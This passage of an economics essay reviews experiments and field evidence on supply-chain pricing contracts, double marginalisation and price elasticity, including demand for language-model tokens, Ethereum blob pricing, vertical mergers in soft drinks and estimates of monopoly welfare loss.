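Orders under the two contracts were well below the best quantity, but joint profit is nearly flat around its peak, so the loss in profit was proportionally smaller than the shortfall in orders. The percentages of the maximum joint profit are slightly too high, because orders varied from round to round and joint profit falls faster the further an order is from the peak.

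Human suppliers fell short because they didn't take on enough risk. To reach the best order, a supplier who charged about 9 for each unit sold had to charge only about 1 for each unsold unit. On average, suppliers charged between 2.50 and 4.40 per unsold unit. Niederhoff and Kouvelis (2019), in *Effective and necessary*, likewise find that contracts of this kind can fail when the parties strongly dislike risk, and that a plain wholesale price sometimes performs well enough.

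The human retailers in the wholesale-price treatments made a different mistake. They ordered too much, which unintentionally raised joint profit. Their orders lay between the best quantity and average demand and moved only slowly towards the best quantity. Keser and Paleologo's retailers, who faced human suppliers, ordered less than the best quantity even though average demand was above it, so the kind of miscalculation Katok and Wu observed doesn't explain their low orders. These retailers may have been punishing suppliers or pressing for a better price, though the two experiments also differed in their costs and demand.

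### Whether a fixed fee restores joint profit

*Does Format of Pricing Contract Matter?* (Ho and Zhang, 2004) tested whether suppliers who can charge a fixed fee sell at cost, as theory predicts. The experiment used the same numbers as the earlier retail example, a cost of 2 and demand of 10 − p. Students played 11 rounds, each with a new partner and a randomly assigned role, and a table replaced the final customers.

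When suppliers could set only a wholesale price, the results were close to the theory's predictions. Suppliers charged 5.47 on average, against a predicted 6, and retailers charged 7.75, against a predicted 8. Joint profit was 73% of the maximum, against a predicted 75%, so double marginalisation occurred even though participants had a financial incentive to avoid it.

The fixed fee didn't help. Suppliers set the wholesale price well above cost and asked for a modest fee. Retailers rejected more than a quarter of the offers, and both sides earned nothing when they did. A retailer who accepted the average terms and priced well would have earned about 4, the same as it would earn in theory under a wholesale price alone.

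Ho and Zhang also presented the same contract as a quantity discount, since a fee of F plus w per unit is identical to an average price of w + F/q for q units. Their full results appeared in 2008 as *Designing Pricing Contracts for Boundedly Rational Customers*. With the discount wording, suppliers asked for a higher fee and a lower wholesale price, retailers accepted more often, and joint profit rose from 70% to 76% of the maximum. In theory, the wording should make no difference and both contracts should reach 100%.

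Their explanation is loss aversion. A retailer regards the fee as a loss, and each unit of it hurts as much as λ units of forgone profit. Raising the fee therefore costs the supplier more of the retailer's goodwill than it brings in, so the supplier earns some of its profit through the wholesale price instead. With these numbers, the supplier's best wholesale price is

(12λ − 10)/(2λ − 1).

The predicted price equals the cost of 2 when λ is 1. Ho and Zhang estimate that λ is 1.57 with an explicit fee and 1.22 with the discount, which gives prices of 4.13 and 3.22. The average prices in their 2004 data were 4.05 and 3.20. The predictions are close partly because Ho and Zhang chose λ to fit these prices, along with the fees and refusals.

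### A replication with mixed results

*A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* repeated ten prominent experiments, including this one. *Replication Report for "Designing Pricing Contracts for Boundedly Rational Customers"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes the results from 263 participants in Dallas and 120 in Michigan.

| Sample and wording | Wholesale price | Fee | Offers accepted | Joint profit if accepted | Joint profit overall |
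|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fixed fee | 3.96 | 5.24 | 74% | 94% | 70% |
| Original, discount | 3.41 | 6.95 | 82% | 93% | 76% |
| Dallas, fixed fee | 4.66 | 4.17 | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Dallas, discount | 4.38 | 5.68 | 71% | 89% | 63% |
| Michigan, fixed fee | 4.27 | 4.47 | 81% | 87% | 71% |
| Michigan, discount | 4.04 | 5.42 | 84% | 89% | 75% |

In all three samples, the discount wording led to a lower wholesale price and a higher fee. It raised joint profit in the original study and, less clearly, in Michigan (p = 0.11), but not in Dallas, where retailers accepted fewer discount offers.

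Ho and Zhang disputed the Dallas result in their *Author Response to Replication of Ho and Zhang (2008)* (2022, with a 2023 addendum), arguing that the first Dallas participants were confused and frustrated. The discount required participants to calculate X + Y/(10 − P), and some calculated (X + Y)/(10 − P) instead. The replication team then changed the software to supply the correct answer after a mistake. When Ho and Zhang pool only the later sessions from both sites, joint profit is 71% with the discount and 66% with the fixed fee (p = 0.039).

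Confusion is a plausible reason to distrust the early sessions, but Ho and Zhang chose this subset after seeing the earlier results. All of these significance tests, including the original one, also treat every offer as independent, although each student took part in up to 11 rounds, and this makes differences look more certain than they are. The two wordings differed by at most 7 percentage points in any sample, while both contracts fell at least 24 points short of the 100% that theory predicts.

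These figures leave out the final customers. If those customers were real buyers with demand of 10 − p, the original study's fixed fee would have given an efficiency ratio of about 0.47 and the discount about 0.53, compared with a predicted 0.44 for a plain wholesale price. Retail prices fell below 7 once there was a fee, so customers would have gained even though joint profit hardly changed.

### Fairness, fear, loss aversion and error

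Replacing one side with a computer separates concerns about other people from mistakes. Suppliers charged programmed retailers the profit-maximising wholesale price, so inability to find that price is unlikely to explain why they charge human retailers less. This comparison does not settle whether sellers care about buyers or only expect them to retaliate. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle's hidden-number treatment bears on that question, because a seller who was simply generous would have no obvious reason to be more generous to two buyers than to four. The seller's fear of refusals explains the difference better.

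Sellers can be cautious with human buyers even when those buyers do not refuse any offers. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle cite a 1991 experiment by Douglas Davis and Arlington Williams on sellers with market power. Prices stayed at least $0.30 above the competitive level in all four sessions with simulated buyers, but departed from that level in only one of the four sessions with human buyers. Davis and Williams suggested that sellers price more tentatively when they know the buyers are people.

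The best evidence for loss aversion comes from an experiment that described the same demand in two ways. Katok and Wu gave retailers a buyback contract and a revenue-sharing contract with identical payments: 9 for each unit sold and 1 for each unsold unit. Demand ranged from 50 to 150. Inexperienced retailers ordered 116 units under the buyback and 103 under revenue sharing. When the instructions instead described demand as 50 guaranteed sales plus 0 to 100 more, they ordered 103 under the buyback and 115 under revenue sharing. Because only the description changed, neither the contracts' payments nor a fixed attitude to risk can explain the reversal. The revenue share the retailer pays on the 50 certain sales looks like a sure loss, and describing those sales separately makes that loss less noticeable.

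The effect faded with experience. Among retailers who had already played 100 rounds with a different contract, orders under the two contracts were within 2 units of each other, whichever way the contracts were described. Ho and Zhang's participants played only 11 rounds, so their estimates of λ may describe beginners better than purchasing managers. But experience did not remove every mistake. Under the two risk-sharing contracts, some groups of retailers moved away from the best order over time, and retailers kept ordering more after a round of high demand.

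Random error also matters. In Dallas, retail prices varied about twice as much as in the original fixed-fee treatment, and accepted contracts earned a smaller share of the maximum profit. Some suppliers there proposed terms under which the retailer would lose money at every retail price. Refusing such an offer is sensible, so it is not evidence of fairness concerns or loss aversion.

A longer relationship can help people reach better terms. Katok and Wu describe a follow-up by Wu in which human suppliers faced human retailers who could place the best order or punish the supplier with a very small one. Over time, participants agreed on contracts that were more efficient than those suppliers had offered to computers, and divided the profit more equally. Concern for fairness can therefore reduce joint profit, as refusals did in the posted-offer markets, or raise it if the threat of punishment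 pushes the supplier to share risk.

### Small stakes, few buyers and assigned values

In Engle-Warnick and Ruffle's markets, the average buyer earned about 43 US cents per round, so a refusal cost only cents. Sellers earned about $30 in total and buyers about $17. Ho and Zhang's students earned $14 on average. A firm that refuses a profitable order may lose enough money to close a production line, which should make refusal rarer. But a large buyer may gain far more from a lasting price cut than any student could.

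The markets with human buyers had two to five buyers each. When a provider has many small users, one refusal barely affects it, and the price difference between markets with two and four buyers suggests that the effect of a refusal weakens quickly as buyers are added. The results are therefore more relevant to a wholesaler with a few large customers than to a network operator with a million households. Participants also often knew the other side's costs exactly, which a household never does.

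The method's main limitation is that experimenters assign buyers' values, so the experiments can't measure what users want or how strongly they respond to price, which determines the size of the markup in any real market. They can test whether sellers follow the pricing rule when they know demand, but estimates of the elasticity have to come from other evidence.

Most participants were students. Katok and Wu mention several studies in which students and professionals performed alike. They also mention one by Gary Bolton and colleagues in which teaching people how to choose the best order improved students' decisions but had almost no effect on managers' decisions.

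## Evidence from operating markets

In an operating market, users bring their own values, so sales data can show how strongly they respond to price. That response can be checked against the markup rule, which rules out any price at which the provider's elasticity is below 1. If a researcher estimates an elasticity of 0.5, either the seller isn't maximising its current profit, the estimate is wrong, or it describes a demand curve that the seller doesn't face.

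When one of ten similar sellers raises its price by 1%, many of its users go to the other nine. When all ten raise their prices, users can only pay more or buy less. Demand in the whole market is therefore less elastic than demand for any one seller, and competition can hold prices at a level where market demand is quite inelastic. The test applies to each seller's own elasticity, so a market elasticity of 0.5 shows only that the sellers aren't acting as a single monopolist.

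### Why raw prices and sales mislead

The simplest way to estimate elasticity is to plot the logarithm of sales against the logarithm of price and measure the slope. This fails when changes in demand also change the price. If both users in the running example come to value the service more, so that each user's a rises by 2, the best price rises from 5 to 6 and sales rise from 6 to 8. A researcher comparing prices and sales before and after the change would wrongly conclude that users buy more when the price goes up.

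If marginal cost rises from 2 to 3 instead, the price rises to 5.50 and sales fall to 5. This change gives the true slope of demand: sales fall by 2 units for each increase of 1 in the price. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that changes the price but affects sales only through the price. A change in costs is the standard example.

### Language models sold by the token

The broadest figures on metered digital services come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the OpenRouter platform. It found that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, and it describes demand as inelastic.

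The figure is the slope of a line through a scatter of different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model became cheaper. Better models cost more and attract more users, which flattens the line. In the data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as the small open model Qwen 2 7B and handled about 9,000 times as many tokens, but raising Qwen's price would be unlikely to attract more users.

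*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that host the same open-source model at different prices, using 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter. The estimated price elasticity of demand is 0.55 when controlling only for the date, 1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model, and 1.11 when also controlling for daily changes in each model's popularity and for each host's usual sales. Holding the model fixed therefore roughly doubles the estimate and moves it above the threshold of 1.

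Even an elasticity of 1.11 is hard to reconcile with the markup rule. A host facing that elasticity should charge about ten times its marginal cost, yet more than 20 hosts compete to sell some of these models. The true response is probably larger, because day-to-day price differences miss customers who take longer to switch. Demirer and colleagues argue similarly that, across the whole market, firms need time to decide whether to use language models at all, so a short-run elasticity near 1 is compatible with much larger growth in usage as prices fall year after year.

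Closed models don't allow such a comparison because every host charges nearly the same price. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead compare different models, controlling for measured capability, speed and developer. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 from 11,004 weekly observations on 261 model versions, and note that this is incompatible with their own pricing condition.

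Zhang and colleagues found no instrument that worked. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released very cheap models in January 2025, which might have forced other developers to cut prices, but posted prices barely moved. When the researchers ran the same calculation on every eight-week period in their data, the DeepSeek period gave a typical result. Their estimate of 0.7 therefore reflects persistent differences between expensive and cheap models, and it is too low if the expensive ones have advantages that benchmarks miss.

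Other evidence in the same study gives higher values. The table shows the price coefficient, which is almost the same as a version's elasticity when its market share is small.

| Evidence | Price coefficient |
|---|---|
| Price differences between versions | 0.69 |
| Changes in a version's own list price | 0.87 (range 0.36 to 1.49) |
| Gross margin of 73%, each version priced separately | 1.39 |
| Gross margin of 73%, a developer's versions priced together | 1.87 |

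The last two rows can't test the markup rule, because Zhang and colleagues used the rule to calculate them. The second row is the closest to an experiment, and its range includes 1. Its estimate also allows for slow adjustment, with only about 12% of the eventual response to a price change coming in the first week and half of it taking more than five weeks. A study of only the first week would find an elasticity of about 0.1 instead of the full 0.87.

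An analyst also has to assume how much users could have bought but didn't. Lisk (2026) estimates an average elasticity of 0.78 for language-model products. Lowering the multiplier that sets the size of the potential market from 2 to 1.5 raises the estimate to 1.10. Whether the same sales records pass the test therefore depends on the multiplier, which nobody observes.

### Rivals and prices kept low for growth

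The single-provider model fits a language-model developer better if its users rarely switch to rivals. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines switching around three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious drop for other developers' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without a visible drop for any comparable model. The paper does not estimate an elasticity, which would have required price changes within a model.

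But OpenRouter's daily traffic grew about fivefold in the three months he studied, which could have hidden losses to rivals. Over a longer period, Zhang and colleagues find that newer versions from other developers take four-fifths of the market share that a version loses. Developers therefore seem to have some pricing power for a few weeks or months and much less over a year.

A seller's own elasticity may be below 1 because it is sacrificing profit now to win users. Competition can't be the explanation, since rivals make that elasticity larger. In the running example, a provider that charged 3 would sell 10 units at an elasticity of 0.6, and the efficiency ratio would be 0.975. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets current prices this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a plain price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount, which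 its theory associates with putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. Gross margins of around 73% don't suggest a large sacrifice, though, unless training costs are very large relative to the margin on each token.

The OpenRouter data come mostly from software developers who chose a platform that makes switching easy. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a chatbot through its own app. These groups probably have lower elasticities and may matter more to a model developer's pricing.

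### A price set by a formula

Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a formula, rather than a seller, sets the price of its data space. Companies called rollups process transactions elsewhere and post the records to Ethereum in blobs of 128 KiB. The formula raises the price of a blob when usage exceeds a target and lowers it when usage falls short, much as Low and Lapsley's rule does for network links. The protocol destroys the revenue, so nobody has a reason to maximise it.

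On 7 May 2025, an upgrade doubled the target from 3 to 6 blobs per block, and within a day the price fell from about $1.40 per blob to almost nothing. The date had been public for weeks, and the price fell because supply grew, so the event is close to a true experiment. *Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (Ghasemlu, 2026) compares purchases by 15 rollups in the 28 days before and after the upgrade and finds that they rose by 24%, which implies an elasticity of 0.19 at the old price.

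To see how often such a rise occurs by chance, Ghasemlu applied the same method to 516 dates without an upgrade. The resulting range for the true rise is 8% to 40%, so the elasticity is at most 0.31. A second method, which accounts for one large rollup dominating the data, gives a range from a fall of 8% to a rise of 52%. Both ranges imply an elasticity well below 1. The price of Ethereum's currency also jumped the next day, which probably increased activity, so the response to the blob price alone may be smaller.

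This result doesn't contradict the markup rule, because no seller was following it. If demand is exponential, as Ghasemlu assumes, the elasticity would reach 1 at about five times the old price, which is what a profit-maximizing seller with no costs would charge. It would sell 37% of what rollups take when blobs are free, and the efficiency ratio would be 0.74. The calculation extrapolates a long way from 28 days of data, and rollups facing such a price for a year might post their records to a cheaper network.

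Anchuri and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2*, estimate how demand for gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work, responds to the fee on Ethereum and on Arbitrum, a rollup. In 16.9 million hourly records from Arbitrum, a 1% higher fee is associated with 0.094% more gas, because the fee formula raises the fee when the network is busy. Using the fee each account last paid as an instrument for its current fee, they find elasticities of 0.006 on Ethereum and 0.036 on Arbitrum.

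These tiny estimates cover only how much gas an account uses per transaction. Anchuri and Mamageishvili hold the number of transactions fixed, so the estimates leave out users who stay away when the fee is high. The previous hour's fee is also a weak and possibly biased instrument. Busy periods can last for hours, so a high fee in one hour may reflect demand that is still high in the next. Arbitrum's fee spends so much time at its minimum that the previous fee explains less than 1% of its remaining variation. The blob study is much better evidence about total demand.

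### Mergers that remove a markup

If a supplier and a retailer each add a markup, a merger between them should lower the final price. It is hard to check whether both markups exist because researchers usually can't see wholesale prices. In 2007 Sofia Villas-Boas addressed this problem using supermarket scanner data on yogurt in a US city. She estimated shoppers' demand for each product, then calculated what manufacturers' and retailers' markups would be under several kinds of contract.

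Simple wholesale pricing with two full markups fitted the data poorly. The contracts that fitted best had wholesale prices close to the manufacturers' marginal cost, with the retailers setting the margin. Fixed fees could produce this pattern, as could retailers with strong bargaining power. Either way, a merger would have removed little double marginalisation. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of the demand estimates, from which every markup was inferred.

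Kwoka and Slade (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, who cite Slade's own 2019 review of merger studies, warn regulators against assuming that vertical mergers lower prices. Many studies find that such mergers reduce costs, but most of them cover fairly competitive industries, and there is little evidence on the textbook case of one monopolist selling to another. The evidence they cite also suggests that merged firms don't behave exactly as the theory assumes:

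- A study of US cable television found that each division of an integrated firm gave a dollar of another division's profit only 79 cents' weight when setting prices.
- A study of a breakfast-cereal merger found that the merged firm took time to start maximising its joint profit.
- Most vertically integrated firms ship nothing from one division to the other, which leaves no internal markup to remove.

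A well-measured case is the US soft-drink industry. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo sell concentrate to bottlers, and in 2010 both companies bought some of their largest bottlers. Many of these bottlers also bottled drinks for the independent Dr Pepper Snapple Group, so the acquisitions removed a markup from the Coca-Cola and PepsiCo drinks they sold but not from the Dr Pepper Snapple drinks. *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (Luco and Marshall, 2020) uses this variation to estimate the effect on prices.

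Microeconomic Insights' *Effects of vertical mergers on competition* reports that prices fell by 0.8% to 1.2% for Coca-Cola and PepsiCo products from the merged bottlers, and rose by 1.2% to 1.5% for Dr Pepper Snapple products from the same bottlers. Revenue from the Dr Pepper Snapple products fell by 1.3% compared with areas that the mergers did not affect.

The price of Dr Pepper rose because the merged bottler also earns the profit on Coca-Cola concentrate, so it gains more when a shopper switches from Dr Pepper to Coca-Cola. But cheaper Coca-Cola also reduces demand for Dr Pepper, which is a reason to charge less for it. If demand is linear and each drink's price affects the other's sales equally, the two effects cancel out. Kwoka and Slade describe Michael Salinger's 1991 proof that, in general, both prices can fall, both can rise, or one can fall while the other rises.

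Even with the smallest price fall and the largest price rise in these ranges, shoppers gained as a group if Dr Pepper Snapple products made up less than about a third of their spending on the affected drinks. Kwoka and Slade, however, read an earlier draft of the study as evidence that shoppers did not benefit and may have lost.

All of these changes are small compared with the earlier example of one provider and one retailer, where a merger cut the retail price by 25%, from 8 to 6. The bottlers' contracts may already have kept the extra markup low, as the yogurt study suggests for supermarkets, and the supermarket's own margin remained after the merger.

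### The loss across a whole economy

Economists have used the same triangles to estimate how much market power costs a whole country, with results from about 0.1% of national product to well over 10%. Most of the spread comes from the elasticity they assume. Suppose a firm has sales revenue R, its markup is a share m of its price, and the elasticity is ε. Lowering the price to marginal cost cuts it by a share m and raises the quantity by about ε·m, so the welfare loss is about

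½·ε·m²·R.

In the running example, R is 30, m is 0.6 and the elasticity ε is 5/3, so the loss is 9. Assuming an elasticity of 1 would give a loss of 5.4 instead.

Arnold Harberger made the best-known estimate of the loss in 1954. He measured how far each US manufacturing industry's profit rate was from the average in the 1920s, assumed an elasticity of 1 everywhere, and found a loss of about 0.1% of national product. In 1978 Keith Cowling and Dennis Mueller objected that an elasticity of 1 is inconsistent with modest markups, because a firm that follows the markup rule and has a 10% markup must face an elasticity of 10. The loss is then half of the firm's profit, or ½·m·R.

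| Loss per 100 of sales | Markup of 10% | Markup of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Elasticity from the markup rule | 5 | 15 |

Cowling and Mueller estimated the welfare loss from monopoly power in the United States at about 4% to 13% of gross corporate product, which is smaller than national product. They studied individual firms instead of industry averages. For the highest figure, they also counted advertising and the firms' remaining profits as waste, reasoning that firms spend about that much to win and keep their market power.

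The two elasticities measure responses to different price changes. If one firm alone lowers its price to cost, its sales may rise ten times as fast, in percentage terms, as the price falls, but many of the new customers come from its rivals. If every firm in the industry does so, sales rise only by as much as the industry's lower elasticity implies. Adding up losses firm by firm therefore overstates the total, because it counts some transfers between firms as gains. Harberger's method understates losses because it treats the average profit rate as competitive, which misses any market power that all industries share, and because industry averages hide differences between firms.

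Those differences are central to a 2020 estimate by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi that removing markups would raise US productivity by roughly 15%. When two firms make similar products, the one with the higher markup sells too little and the other too much, and the loss is large because buyers switch easily between them. Markups also accumulate as goods pass from supplier to supplier. The estimate relies on markups inferred from company accounts and on assumptions about how readily buyers switch, so its precision is limited. Harberger's figure is still plausibly much too low, because he ruled out most of these losses by assumption.

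### How researchers infer the joint optimum

Researchers almost never observe a market at its joint optimum, so they use a demand model to predict what users would buy at marginal cost. In December 2025, for example, Ethereum introduced a minimum price for blobs when usage averaged about a third of the target. Ghasemlu calculates that this minimum reduced welfare by 0.40 ether ($1,241) over 296 days under the main elasticity estimate, and by 2.58 ether ($8,039) under the most elastic one. Both losses are tiny, but the second is more than six times the first.

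The May 2025 upgrade comes closest to showing an optimum directly. The price fell to almost zero while there was spare capacity. If carrying an extra blob costs nothing, rollups therefore bought what a planner would have allocated. The 24% rise in purchases implies that the value lost at the old price was about 12% of the fees rollups were paying. Even here, the loss came from too little capacity, because the old price was only rationing a full network.

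Sometimes the model largely determines the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues ask whether developers invest too little in better language models. An improvement takes profit from rivals, which encourages too much investment, and gives users benefits they don't pay for, which leads to too little. With their demand model and the markup rule, the ratio of the first effect to the second is

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s),

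where s is the developer's market share and s₀ is the share of free and minor models. They get 0.74 and conclude that there is too little investment. But this ratio is below 1 whenever s₀ is positive, so no sales data could have led to the opposite conclusion. When they drop the markup rule and use a range of margins and price coefficients instead, the ratio runs from 0.15 to 0.89. With a margin of 80%, it would exceed 1 only if the price coefficient were above 2.3, which is higher than any of their estimates.
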